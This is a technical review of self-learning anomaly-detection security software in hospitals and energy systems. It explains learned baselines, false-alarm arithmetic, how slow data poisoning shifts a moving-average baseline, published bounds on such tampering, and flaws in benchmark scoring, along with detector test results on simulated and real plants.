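# Self-learning AI defence in hospitals and energy systems: evidence of use, failure risks and assurance

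## What self-learning defence is and why it is hard to assure

Self-learning defence is security software that learns a model of normal behaviour from the operator's own data and keeps updating it during use. When a computer, user account or piece of equipment departs from that model, the software raises an alarm or, if its settings allow, blocks the activity. This appeals to hospitals and energy companies because they run old and specialised equipment that is hard to patch, and nobody can list every way of attacking it in advance.

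The idea is older than the products now on sale. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2007), already contains the main distinctions. NIST drafted a revision but retired it, so the 2007 guide has no finished successor.

### Signatures and baselines

A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One of NIST's examples is an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", which is typical of a known piece of malware. The software compares each message with its list of signatures, so it finds no match if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signature-based detection therefore works very well on known threats and badly on new or disguised ones.

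Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a learned baseline of normal activity, without needing a description of the attack. In NIST's example, web activity uses an average of 13% of the bandwidth at a network's internet border during working hours, and a much larger share triggers an alert, whatever the cause. This approach can detect new malware, but it can also flag harmless activity. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files may not run while the software is learning, in which case it will look like an attack when it does run. Analysts also often struggle to find out why an alert was triggered. Most products combine anomaly detection with signatures of known attacks.

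The difference matters for assurance, which is evidence-based confidence that a system does what its supplier or operator claims under stated conditions. A signature detector is the same at every site that has loaded the same list, and it changes when somebody issues a new list. An anomaly detector depends partly on what it learns at each site, so two hospitals that install the same version of the same product will have different detectors after a month.

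### The working cycle

The cycle begins with data. McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, installed four commercial products, one at a time, in a NIST laboratory that held a robotic workcell and a simulated chemical plant. Two read a copy of the network traffic from a switch, without disturbing the traffic itself. Another added small programs, called agents, to the computers to report logged-in users, removable media and processor load. The last used data from the historian, the database where a plant stores its sensor readings.

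The software then turns the raw data into features, which are numbers or categories it can compare. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the usual features for operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as substations, ventilation or pumps. These features include which devices communicate with each other, how much and how often, when users log in, and the normal range of each process value. They also include function codes, the numbers in an industrial message that specify whether it reads a value, writes one or does something else. OT traffic is often repetitive, since a controller may poll the same sensor at the same interval for years, which makes it promising for detecting unusual activity.

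The software then forms its first baseline during a training period, which NIST says takes days, sometimes weeks. LMU recommends at least two to four weeks of normal operation, including any scheduled maintenance, and longer for seasonal processes, since a heating plant's June data doesn't show how it runs in January. However long the training lasts, the baseline is still "assumed to be normal at the time that it is captured", as McCarthy and colleagues put it. If an intruder is already inside, the software learns the intruder's traffic as normal.

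Once training ends, the software scores new data. Write xₜ for the features at time t and Bₜ for the baseline at that time. The rest of the cycle is then three lines:

- score: sₜ = S(xₜ, Bₜ), a number that grows with the distance between the new data and the baseline
- decision: raise an alarm or act if sₜ > τ, where τ is the threshold
- update: Bₜ₊₁ = U(Bₜ, xₜ), so that the new data become part of the next baseline

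Somebody has to choose the threshold τ. A low threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, and NIST observes that in most cases reducing one kind of error increases the other. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked moments, that the system flags. The two versions can differ greatly. For example, a single one-minute alarm during a six-hour intrusion detects the attack but flags well under 1% of the attacked minutes. The false-positive rate is the share of normal moments or events that the system wrongly flags. Alarm precision is the share of alarms caused by a real attack, and because attacks are rare, it can be low even when the false-positive rate is also low. An operator can also choose τ to fit an alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms it has decided its staff can handle.

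### When the baseline changes

Products differ most in the update line, and some omit it. With a fixed baseline, learning stops when training ends. Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts* describes this approach for Defender for IoT, the company's monitoring product for industrial networks. During learning mode, staff review the alerts and mark expected traffic as authorised. The mode switches off automatically as the sensor detects less and less new traffic, typically after two to six weeks, and any later departure from the baseline triggers an alert. Another edition of the documentation describes three stages (learning, dynamic and operational) and requires the user to switch learning off, so a buyer would have to check which description fits the installed version. GE Vernova, which markets Nozomi Networks' Guardian sensor to energy companies, also describes an automatic switch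 from a learning mode to a protection mode.

Drift is a change in the monitored system that makes a fixed baseline out of date, such as a hospital opening a ward or a utility connecting a solar farm. One response is to retrain the model on a schedule or after each large change, as NIST advises for what it calls static profiles. The model does not change between retrainings, so the operator can test each new version before it goes live.

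The other answer is to update continuously. *Enhancing resilience in complex energy systems through real-time anomaly detection* (Aghazadeh Ardebili, Hasidi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 79 articles, starts from the premise that detectors must adapt all the time, because the data keep changing and people cannot practically intervene by hand. Darktrace, a British security company, bases its marketing on this approach. It claims that its "Self-Learning AI" uses Bayesian probability, graph theory and deep neural networks to learn an organisation from the ground up in real time. In a white paper, Darktrace also says the technology learns "on the job" and keeps learning as the business evolves. The company's account of its OT product names families of techniques but gives no update rate, error rate or rule for keeping a confirmed attack out of the baseline, and an outsider would need all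 of these to judge the method.

A product with a fixed baseline is not self-learning in the sense used here, even if its vendor advertises it as self-learning. A good test result for such a product is not evidence about a product that keeps learning.

### What the software may do on its own

The software's authority to act is a separate setting. At the lowest level, it only raises alarms. In approval mode, it proposes an action that a person must confirm. Under autonomous response, it blocks, isolates or restricts a device or account without waiting for a person. NIST's manual already lists actions of this kind, such as ending a connection, blocking an account or address, and reconfiguring a firewall.

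Darktrace says customers can choose between full autonomy and "human confirmation mode", its name for approval mode, for each device, type of device or section of the network. It also claims that its response cuts off only the anomalous behaviour and lets the equipment carry on as normal. IT Brief UK, a trade outlet, reports that many organisations begin in confirmation mode, but the article is promotional in tone and gives no figure. In Darktrace's *Keep the car running*, a customer describes starting this way at AAA Washington, which is neither a hospital nor a utility.

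Update regime and authority vary independently. A detector with a fixed baseline may be allowed to block, while one that learns every minute may only send e-mails. Knowing that a hospital "uses self-learning AI" therefore tells us little about what the software can do without approval, since the same product may act alone on office laptops but need approval on the network that serves intensive care. Update regime and authority can also interact. When the software cuts off a device, the device's network activity drops, and that drop becomes part of the baseline unless the designers exclude those hours from learning.

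### Where it sits in a hospital and in an energy company

A hospital has office computers, medical devices and building controls. On the office computers, which handle records, mail and billing, the defence software does much the same job as in any other large organisation. Hospitals often cannot install extra software on medical devices such as infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners, so the defence software has to work from their network traffic. NIST counts building automation and physical access control as operational technology (OT), which puts a hospital's ventilation and door locks in the same technical category as equipment in a power station.

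An energy company's business network resembles the hospital's offices. Below it is the control centre, where staff watch and steer the system, and below that are the substations and plants, with controllers wired to breakers, valves and turbines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, arranges these layers by the Purdue model, a common scheme that runs from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). The guidance places small, pre-trained models in some local controllers at level 1, for tasks such as local anomaly detection. It places autonomous defence and threat detection across office and plant data at levels 4 and 5. In this scheme, the software closest to the machinery has usually finished learning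 before it is installed, while the more ambitious systems sit further away and may work on data exported from the plant. Vendors also sell self-learning products for the plant network, and Darktrace and Nozomi Networks were among the companies that contributed to the guidance.

Alarms in these places can have causes other than an intruder. Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues include faulty meters, energy theft and sudden surges in demand among the anomalies that utilities want to find. Operators may want all these alarms, but they complicate any automatic response, because disconnecting a failing meter from the network is the wrong response.

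If the software isolates an office laptop by mistake, the user loses an hour or so. The same mistake on a patient monitor can leave a nurses' station without readings, and on the link to a substation it can leave the control centre unable to see or operate the breakers. The chemical process in McCarthy and colleagues' laboratory is unstable without its controller, which runs on a separate computer and exchanges sensor readings and commands with the plant over the network. The products in that laboratory only watched and raised alarms. If one of them had been able to block traffic and had mistaken the controller's messages for an intrusion, cutting the link would have pushed the process towards the state an attacker might have aimed for.

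CISA and its partners therefore warn that false alarms can cause needless downtime or safety incidents, and that problems in a system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Delay is also risky, because an intruder who reaches the breakers can open them. Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues list healthcare among the sectors that energy disruptions affect, so a utility's wrong decision to act or to wait may leave a hospital running on its generators.

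### What an acceptance test covers

A careful buyer runs an acceptance test before relying on such a system. Testers stage attacks, count the alarms and sign a report. The report describes the detector with the baseline it had on the day of the test, B₀. Six months later the code may be the same, but the baseline now includes all the data the detector has learned from since.

A small calculation with invented settings shows how much the two can differ. Web traffic starts at 13% of the total, as in NIST's network. The alarm sounds when a day's share is more than 5 percentage points above the baseline, and each daily update moves the baseline one tenth of the way towards that day's value. At acceptance, the testers push web traffic to 20%, and the alarm sounds. Later, an intruder begins to send data out over the web, adding 0.4 points a day. The gap between traffic and baseline grows towards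 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 points and never reaches 5. After sixty days, web traffic stands at 37% and the baseline at about 33%, and no alarm has sounded. The testers' 20% would no longer trigger the alarm either. A fixed baseline would have produced an alarm on day 13.

NIST's manual describes the same method, in which an attacker starts with a small amount of malicious activity and slowly increases it until the profile includes it. This is a form of data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with the data a system learns from, so that it accepts harmful behaviour as normal. But a hospital that spends those sixty days moving its records to a cloud service could produce the same curve, and the arithmetic cannot distinguish the move from an attack. During the move, the self-learning system is right to raise no alarm, while the fixed baseline gives a false alarm on day 13 and every day after it.

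Freezing the model therefore does not keep the acceptance test valid. The detector stays the same but the network changes, so the false-positive rate measured in testing no longer applies. With continuous learning, the model changes as well.

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. This is sound practice, and it can show that alarms reach the right people and that a block affects only the intended device. But the early stages give limited assurance about a self-learning system, because a baseline learned on test equipment describes that equipment, and the baseline that matters begins to form only when the software runs on the real network. The agencies do ask operators to keep validating from then on. Shadow mode and a frozen reference make that easier. In shadow mode, the system runs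 on live data but its outputs trigger nothing. A frozen reference is a saved, tested copy of the model or baseline, which the operator keeps unchanged so that it can be compared with the live version or restored. If the two give different results, the operator knows that learning has altered the detector's behaviour, but somebody still has to know what happened on the site to tell whether a new ward or an intruder caused the change.

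## What theory predicts about false alarms and learned baselines

### The base-rate argument

Even a detector that catches every attack can raise alarms that are nearly all false, because attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains this with a medical example. A test is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are ill and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that is ill.

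Bayes' theorem gives the alarm precision of a detector in the same way:

precision = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of decisions that fall within an attack, d is the detection rate (counted by decision) and f is the false-positive rate. Since p is tiny, 1 − p is close to 1, and f must be about as small as p for even half of the alarms to be real.

Axelsson applied the formula to a network with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records, so p is 20 in a million. If f is 1 in 100,000 and the detector misses nothing, 66% of alarms are real. If it misses three attacks in ten, 58% are real. But if f rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. He concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise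 intrusions does. The anomaly detectors whose published results he checked had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

Those results date from the 1990s, and Axelsson admits that the inputs to the calculation are assumptions. He had no good figures for how often intrusions occur. He also couldn't find experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he used studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. Two intrusions a day would be a great many for a substation, and a lower rate makes precision worse.

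A similar formula gives the probability that a record is harmless when the detector raises no alarm. When attacks are this rare, that probability is close to 100%, whatever the detection rate. In Axelsson's network, a broken detector that never raised an alarm would still be right on 99.998% of records. A supplier's claim of "99.9% accuracy" is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate and the missed-attack rate.

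### From a false-positive rate to a day's alarms

Suppose a detector monitors one device and decides every 30 seconds whether something is wrong. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, or 1,051,200 a year. If the device is attacked once a year for an hour, 120 of those decisions fall within the attack. Suppose also that the detector flags all 120.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day, one device | False alarms a year, one device | Precision | False alarms a day, 5,000 devices |
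|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | about 10,500 | 1.1% | 144,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | about 1,051 | 10% | 14,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | about 105 | 53% | 1,440 |
| 0.001% | 0.03 | about 11 | 92% | 144 |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces three false alarms a day on one device and ten a minute across 5,000 devices. The precision column is based on every device being attacked once a year. If only one of the 5,000 is attacked, there are still 120 true alarms but 5.3 million false ones, so about one alarm in 44,000 is real.

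An operator can calculate the highest acceptable false-positive rate from the number of false alarms its staff can handle. If staff can handle 20 false alarms a day, and 5,000 devices together produce 14.4 million decisions a day, the false-positive rate must not exceed 1 in 720,000.

The number of false alarms depends as much on the decision interval as on the false-positive rate. A detector that decides every five minutes instead of every 30 seconds, with the same false-positive rate, produces a tenth as many false alarms. Its precision stays at 10%, because the attack also covers a tenth as many decisions (12 instead of 120). So a buyer who knows the false-positive rate but not the interval can't work out how many false alarms staff will have to handle.

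*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares industrial detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which it treats as a rate that a control room could staff. A control room could plausibly handle that rate from one detector watching a whole process, but not from a separate detector on each of 5,000 devices. The detection rate d also has to be measured at the site, because Blakely found that detection rates on a simulated process did not carry over to a real plant.

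### Grouping alarms into incidents

These figures count decisions, but no security team would open 120 investigations for one hour-long attack. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem. He dealt with it by treating ten log records as one event, and said that a fuller study would need different units for different detectors and intrusions.

Suppose that the software merges consecutive alarms from one device into an incident, and that a false alarm typically lasts ten minutes, or 20 decisions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the year's 1,051 false alarms become about 53 incidents, roughly one a week, which cuts the work by a factor of 20. But grouping reduces the attack's alarms even more, from 120 to a single incident, so precision falls from 10% to about 1 in 54, or just under 2%. Even the 10% overstates how trustworthy alarms are on most days, because all 120 true alarms arrive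 within the same hour and every alarm on the other 364 days of the year is false.

Another option is to ignore an alarm unless it persists. If false alarms were independent of each other, requiring three in a row would turn 0.1% into one in a billion, or about five false incidents a year across all 5,000 devices. They are not independent, because a maintenance job that runs for an hour can look unusual 120 times in a row. A persistence rule therefore filters out momentary glitches but still flags longer legitimate changes, and it gives a real intruder a little more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a decision problem. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper offers "waiting-time policies" as a middle course.

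Grouping alarms across devices can save more work. If a faulty network switch sets off alarms on 300 devices, a person needs to look only once, provided the software has a record of which devices share that switch. But if the software groups too broadly, the alarm from a real attack on one of the 300 ends up in an incident that somebody has already closed as a fault.

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisit Axelsson's argument and call for analysts to study false positives as closely as true ones. This is useful because the false-positive rate, f, combines many causes, some of which are easy to remove. If one badly scheduled backup produces half of the false alarms, rescheduling it halves f for every device without any change to the detector.

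### Unusual and malicious

Many false alarms occur because a detector correctly identifies unusual activity that is harmless. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue that intrusion detection is unusually hard for machine learning, partly for this reason. Treating every departure from the baseline as an attack assumes that the baseline covers all harmless activity, which is the "closed world" of the title. In real networks, harmless activity that the baseline doesn't cover appears all the time.

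A better model does not remove the gap, because the score in the previous section's working cycle, sₜ = S(xₜ, Bₜ), depends only on the data and the baseline. Whether an action is malicious depends on who took it and whether they had permission, and the data may not show either. If a nurse and a thief with the nurse's password open the same records from the same computer at the same hour, x and the score are identical, so no threshold can tell the two apart.

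Suppose a hospital opens a ward with 40 monitored devices that have no history. The devices connect to the records system for the first time, and night staff log in from computers that were not there last week. If the detector flags all 40 devices at every decision for one day, it raises 115,200 false alarms, eight times the usual daily total for the 5,000 devices above at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These alarms are all correct as reports of new behaviour. The hospital's project plan would explain that behaviour, but the plan is not in the network traffic that the detector monitors.

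A grid operator that switches to storm operation is a harder case than a new hospital ward, which opens once and on a known date. During a storm, control-room staff reroute power through lines they seldom use, repair crews log in remotely at three in the morning, and breakers open and reclose as branches hit the wires. All of this activity is legitimate, but most of it is unusual. An intruder who opened a breaker that night would be doing something that staff were also doing. Raising the alarm threshold for the duration of the storm would reduce false alarms but also help to hide the intruder. Leaving it unchanged would flood the control room with alarms when staff have the least time to check them.

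Conversely, an attack need not be unusual. In the lowest of Blakely's four severity tiers, the simulated attacker draws false values from a distribution fitted to each instrument's normal variation, which makes them hard to detect by construction. One attack pattern in the same work makes small, infrequent changes to setpoints (a controller's target values), each of which could pass for an operator's adjustment. Blakely trained the detectors on a fixed record, but a self-learning defence faces the same difficulty, because updating a baseline adds no information about whether a change was permitted.

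In theory, unusual behaviour is still useful evidence where legitimate changes are rare, so anomaly detection should work better there. On a substation link that has carried the same polling messages for years, a new device is rare whatever the reason for it, and worth a phone call to check. On a hospital's guest Wi-Fi, new devices are routine, so the appearance of one is not evidence of an attack. Anomaly detection should work less well in the ward and storm examples because legitimate changes are no longer rare.

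### The adaptation dilemma

Letting the baseline learn legitimate changes is the obvious way to handle them, but it risks data poisoning, which Axelsson already lists among the known problems of anomaly detection.

The simplest baseline that keeps learning is a moving average. Let m be the baseline, x the new value and a a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. After each observation the baseline becomes

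m′ = (1 − a)m + ax

and the software raises an alarm whenever x is more than k away from m. The update can also be written as m′ − m = a(x − m). So if x stays within the alarm limit, the baseline moves by at most ak in one step, and by at most n·ak in n steps. There is no ceiling on n. Given enough time, the baseline can travel any distance without an alarm. In the web-traffic example of the previous section, a was one tenth and k was 5 percentage points, which gives a speed limit of 0.5 points a day. The rise of 0.4 points a day stayed under it.

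Reducing a lowers the speed limit, but it also prolongs the alarms after a legitimate change. Suppose that traffic jumps by J = 15 points when the new ward opens and stays at the new level, and that the software also learns from flagged data. After n updates the remaining gap is J(1 − a)ⁿ, and the alarm sounds every day until the gap falls to k.

| Learning speed a | Largest shift per day without an alarm (ak) | Largest shift in 30 days without an alarm | Days of alarms after an honest jump of 15 points |
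|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 75 points | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 15 points | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 points | 1.5 points | 110 |
| 0 (fixed baseline) | 0 | 0 | every day until somebody retrains it |

The daily speed limit multiplied by the days of alarms is 5 to 5.5 in each of the first three rows. For small a, this product is close to k·ln(J/k), which does not depend on a. Changing the learning speed therefore cannot reduce both quantities, and halving the speed limit on a slow attack roughly doubles the days of false alarms after each legitimate jump. Lowering the alarm limit k from 5 to 3 helps a little, reducing the product from 5.5 to 4.8, but ordinary daily fluctuations then trigger the alarm more often, and the base-rate arithmetic applies to every extra false alarm.

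Designers can also exclude flagged data from the baseline, so that the system never learns to treat a sudden attack as normal. But then it never learns to treat the new ward as normal either, and the alarm continues until a person accepts the new level. Excluding flagged data has no effect on a slow shift, because the shift is never flagged.

A moving average also gives older data progressively less weight. With a = 0.1 and daily updates, a storm day retains less than 0.2% of its original weight after sixty days, so next winter's storm will look as unusual as the last one did. Slower learning would retain more of the storm's weight, but with the drawback shown in the table's last column.

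### What a frozen reference adds

The moving average limits how fast the baseline can move, and a frozen reference can limit how far it moves before someone is alerted. If m₀ is the saved baseline that was tested, a second alarm can sound whenever the live baseline m is more than K away from m₀, however slowly it got there. With K set at 10 points, the slow rise in web traffic triggers this second alarm around day 35.

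The hospital's move to a cloud service would cross the limit on the same day, because legitimate growth moves m just as an attack does. A network whose traffic grows by 20 points a year for ordinary reasons will cross the limit about twice a year. Each time, someone has to find out what happened and either restore the old baseline or adopt the live one as the new reference. Adopting the live baseline resets the count to zero, so a mistaken approval lets a patient attacker move m by another K.

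Choosing K raises a milder form of the adaptation dilemma. A smaller K brings more reviews, while a larger K allows more hidden movement, but each review covers weeks of change at once, which a team can investigate properly. If an intruder was already active when the operator saved m₀, restoring m₀ makes the system treat the intruder's traffic as normal again.

### What can be proved about tampering

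In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010; journal version 2012) prove how far an attacker can move one simple kind of learned baseline. Their detector represents each observation as a point in a space with many dimensions, takes the average of the points as its centre, and flags any new point more than a fixed distance r from the centre. One of its update rules is the moving average above, with k = r and a = 1/n, where n is the number of observations the detector holds in memory.

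The attacker's progress D is the distance that the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, measured in radii. After i tampered observations:

- with unlimited memory, D is at most ln(1 + i/n), where n counts the initial training observations
- with fixed memory, D reaches i/n if the attacker controls all the incoming data and plays the best strategy
- with fixed memory and an attacker who controls only a share ν of the data, the expected value of D never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however large i becomes

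With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 tampered observations against unlimited memory and 3,000 against fixed memory. Unlimited memory is safer because each new observation counts for less than the one before. For the same reason, as Kloft and Laskov point out, the detector gradually loses its ability to follow legitimate change, even though it learns in use for that purpose. They also considered other rules for choosing which old observation to discard. Discarding one at random gives the same expected result as the moving average. When the detector discarded the observation most similar to the new one, the attacker's progress in simulations was still linear, and with many features it was faster than against the moving average.

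A short calculation explains the third result, which is encouraging. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, that share pushes the centre forward by an average of ν/n radii in each step. When the centre is D radii from its starting point, the honest share pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the data can shift the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and one with 20% by 0.25 radii. An attack that needs a bigger shift can be expected to fail even if it continues for years.

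This depends on the detector continuing to learn from honest data, which pulls the centre back. As the centre moves, some honest observations fall outside the radius, so the detector flags them and does not learn from them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a ceiling α on the false-positive rate. When the rate passes the ceiling, the detector loads a safe saved state (a frozen reference in the sense used here) and temporarily stops learning. The limit on D then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, it is 0.058 radii, barely more than before. In a trial on recorded web traffic, the theory predicted that an attacker would need a share of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

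Some of the proofs' assumptions deliberately favour the attacker. The attacker knows the algorithm and the exact state of the model at every moment, and can add data but not alter anyone else's. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the initial centre comes entirely from clean data, that the radius never changes, and that the detector learns only from observations it has classified as normal. They leave out attacks that flood the detector with junk until the operator switches it off.

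Two further assumptions matter more for hospitals and energy companies. One is that the attacker controls only part of the data. This is reasonable for a public web server with thousands of visitors, but not for a detector that keeps a separate baseline for each device, because an intruder who has taken over an infusion pump or a substation controller may produce all of that device's traffic. Then ν is 1, the limit ν/(1 − ν) becomes infinite, and only the weaker result i/n remains. If a hundred pumps of the same model shared a baseline and one were compromised, ν would fall to 1%, but the baseline would ignore differences between the pumps.

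The proof of safety also assumes that there is no drift, meaning that honest data keep coming from one unchanging distribution around the initial centre. When a ward opens, honest observations move away from that centre and the false-positive rate passes its ceiling. The safeguard then reloads the old state and suspends learning, just when the detector has a legitimate change to learn. The safeguard also requires a trustworthy estimate of the false-positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. On a live network, somebody would still have to establish which of the alarms in that batch were false.

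The theorems do not carry over to other algorithms either. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish a security guarantee, because security concerns what an attacker might do and not only what happens on average. They argue that a useful proof has to address a specific attack on a specific algorithm. Such a proof for a commercial product would require at least the update rule and the share of the data that one compromised device can supply. Without an update rate from Darktrace, for instance, an outsider cannot calculate even the simple speed limit ak for its OT product.

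## Tests of detectors on simulators, testbeds and real plants

The formulas in the previous section need a detection rate and a false-positive rate, which only tests can provide. Companies publish few records of real attacks on plants, so researchers stage their own. Many use a simulator, a program that calculates how a plant would behave. A popular one is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical works. Others use a testbed, a small physical installation built to be attacked, and a few add artificial attacks to recordings from a working plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 12% of the methods had ever run on real industrial data, mainly because companies keep such data confidential.

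Nearly all the detectors in these tests learned from a record of past operation and then stopped learning, so their results are evidence about fixed detectors. The one exception, described below, learned in rounds from both attacks and normal data.

### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many papers on anomaly detection report a single number, F1, which combines alarm precision with the detection rate:

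F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, and F1 is close to 0 if either precision or recall is. Both are normally calculated by counting individual moments. Before calculating F1, many researchers apply point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, is that a person who receives one alarm can look at the data around it and find the rest of the attack.

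That is a fair description of a control room, but it gives odd results when the score is calculated. Suppose a detector makes a decision every 30 seconds for a day, 2,880 in all, and a one-hour attack covers 120 of them. The detector is a random number generator that flags about 1% of moments without using the data. Suppose it flags 29 moments, one of which happens to fall within the attack.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
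|---|---|---|
| Attacked moments counted as detected | 1 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms | 28 | 28 |
| Alarm precision | 3.4% | 81% |
| Detection rate | 0.8% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The generator has about a 70% chance of hitting a one-hour attack at least once and a 99.9% chance of hitting a six-hour attack, so long attacks inflate its score further. The adjusted score counts a false alarm as one moment but a lucky hit as 120. *Navigating the Metric Maze* notes that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid this imbalance. In the example, precision would then stay at 3.4% and F1 would fall to 0.07.

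*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that point adjustment distorts published results and can rank methods in the wrong order. After the adjustment, even random anomaly scores can match the best published methods. Without it, an untrained model did about as well as existing methods. The adjustment is therefore only part of the problem, and some published methods may have learned little that helps them detect anomalies.

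Point adjustment also ignores delay, as the survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out. An alarm in the last minute of a six-hour attack gets the same credit as one in the first minute. Some variants give credit only if the alarm comes within a set number of time steps from the start of the attack, or only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack.

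Researchers have proposed several replacement scores, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tried to fool them with random detectors on six collections of test data. When Lyu reported a single run, none of the scores could be fooled much. When Lyu ran the random detector several times and reported only the best attempt, one score became easy to fool with three attempts, and scores based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC) with about nine to eleven. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores based on precision barely changed with more attempts, except on one of the six collections. Buyers should therefore ask how many versions a supplier ran before choosing which benchmark result to publish.

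### One set of disturbances on two processes

Blakely's October 2026 preprint from Argonne National Laboratory tests the same 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 53 channels of readings and commands, and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop, which has 143 channels. He set a false-positive rate of 0.1% before seeing any results, and reports the share of disturbed moments each detector flags at that rate. He uses neither F1 nor point adjustment.

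Comparing two plants is difficult because each has its own faults. Blakely dealt with this by writing each disturbance once, in terms of the roles instruments play. The flow disturbance, for example, needs a flow that oscillates, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A separate file for each process lists the instruments that can fill those roles. Each disturbance scales with the instrument's range, so a moderate disturbance on one process is also moderate on the other. Nine disturbances ran on the sodium loop and seven on the simulator, which lacks the equipment for the other two.

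The main results come from the second of four severity tiers. At this tier the false values are often far from normal operation but stay within each instrument's permitted range, so they do not trigger an ordinary high-or-low limit alarm. The table gives detection rates by moment for two of the four families of detector. The classical family has four established statistical methods, including principal component analysis, which learns how readings usually move together. The neural family has an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild normal readings, and a network that forecasts the next readings from recent ones.

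| Disturbance | Classical, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, real plant | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples moved together | 1.00 | not run | 0.12 | not run |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes that mimic an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
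| Linked readings moved in a consistent way | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | 1.00 | not run | 0.10 | not run |
| Sensor precision degraded over time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Earlier readings replayed in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow false drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The neural detectors did well on several of these disturbances in the simulator but never exceeded 0.12 on the real plant. The classical family dropped sharply on only one disturbance, the flow oscillation, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The family of detectors that track statistical dependencies between channels reached at least 0.84 on five of the simulator's seven disturbances. On the plant, it reached 1.00 on degraded precision and no more than 0.02 on anything else.

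The classical figures overstate what an operator could expect, because each is the best result from any classical detector on that disturbance, and an operator has to choose a detector before the attack. The comparison also favours the classical family because it has four detectors and the neural family has two.

All four families missed the replay attack on both processes, probably because the replayed readings were once genuine and so match the baseline. To detect a replay, a defender would probably need evidence from outside the readings, such as a check that each message is fresh or a second instrument that the intruder doesn't control.

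Blakely explains another two misses. His change-point detector scores how fast the readings are changing. Adding a constant to a reading does not alter the differences between successive readings, and on the plant the detector's AUC for such a disturbance was 0.500, which is chance. A sensor pinned to a fixed value changes even less than a healthy one, which always carries some noise, so the detector gave it a lower anomaly score than normal operation. Principal component analysis, which uses the levels of the readings, separated the pinned sensors perfectly. The change-point detector scored 1.000 on four other disturbances, so an average over all nine would have hidden the two misses.

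He also tested the simplest alternative, a limit alarm. It raised no false alarms, but for most disturbances it flagged nothing at the first three severity tiers, and at the most severe tier its median detection rate was only 0.109.

### What a rate per moment leaves open

A detector with a detection rate of 0.12 may still be useful. If the flags are spread evenly across attacks, it would flag about 14 of the 120 moments in a one-hour attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, normal operation produces about one false alarm every eight hours, so 14 flags in one hour would get somebody's attention. But a detector that flags one attack in eight from beginning to end and misses the other seven would also have a rate of 0.12. Blakely's rates do not show which case applies, and he warns that they are not the share of disturbances that a detector notices.

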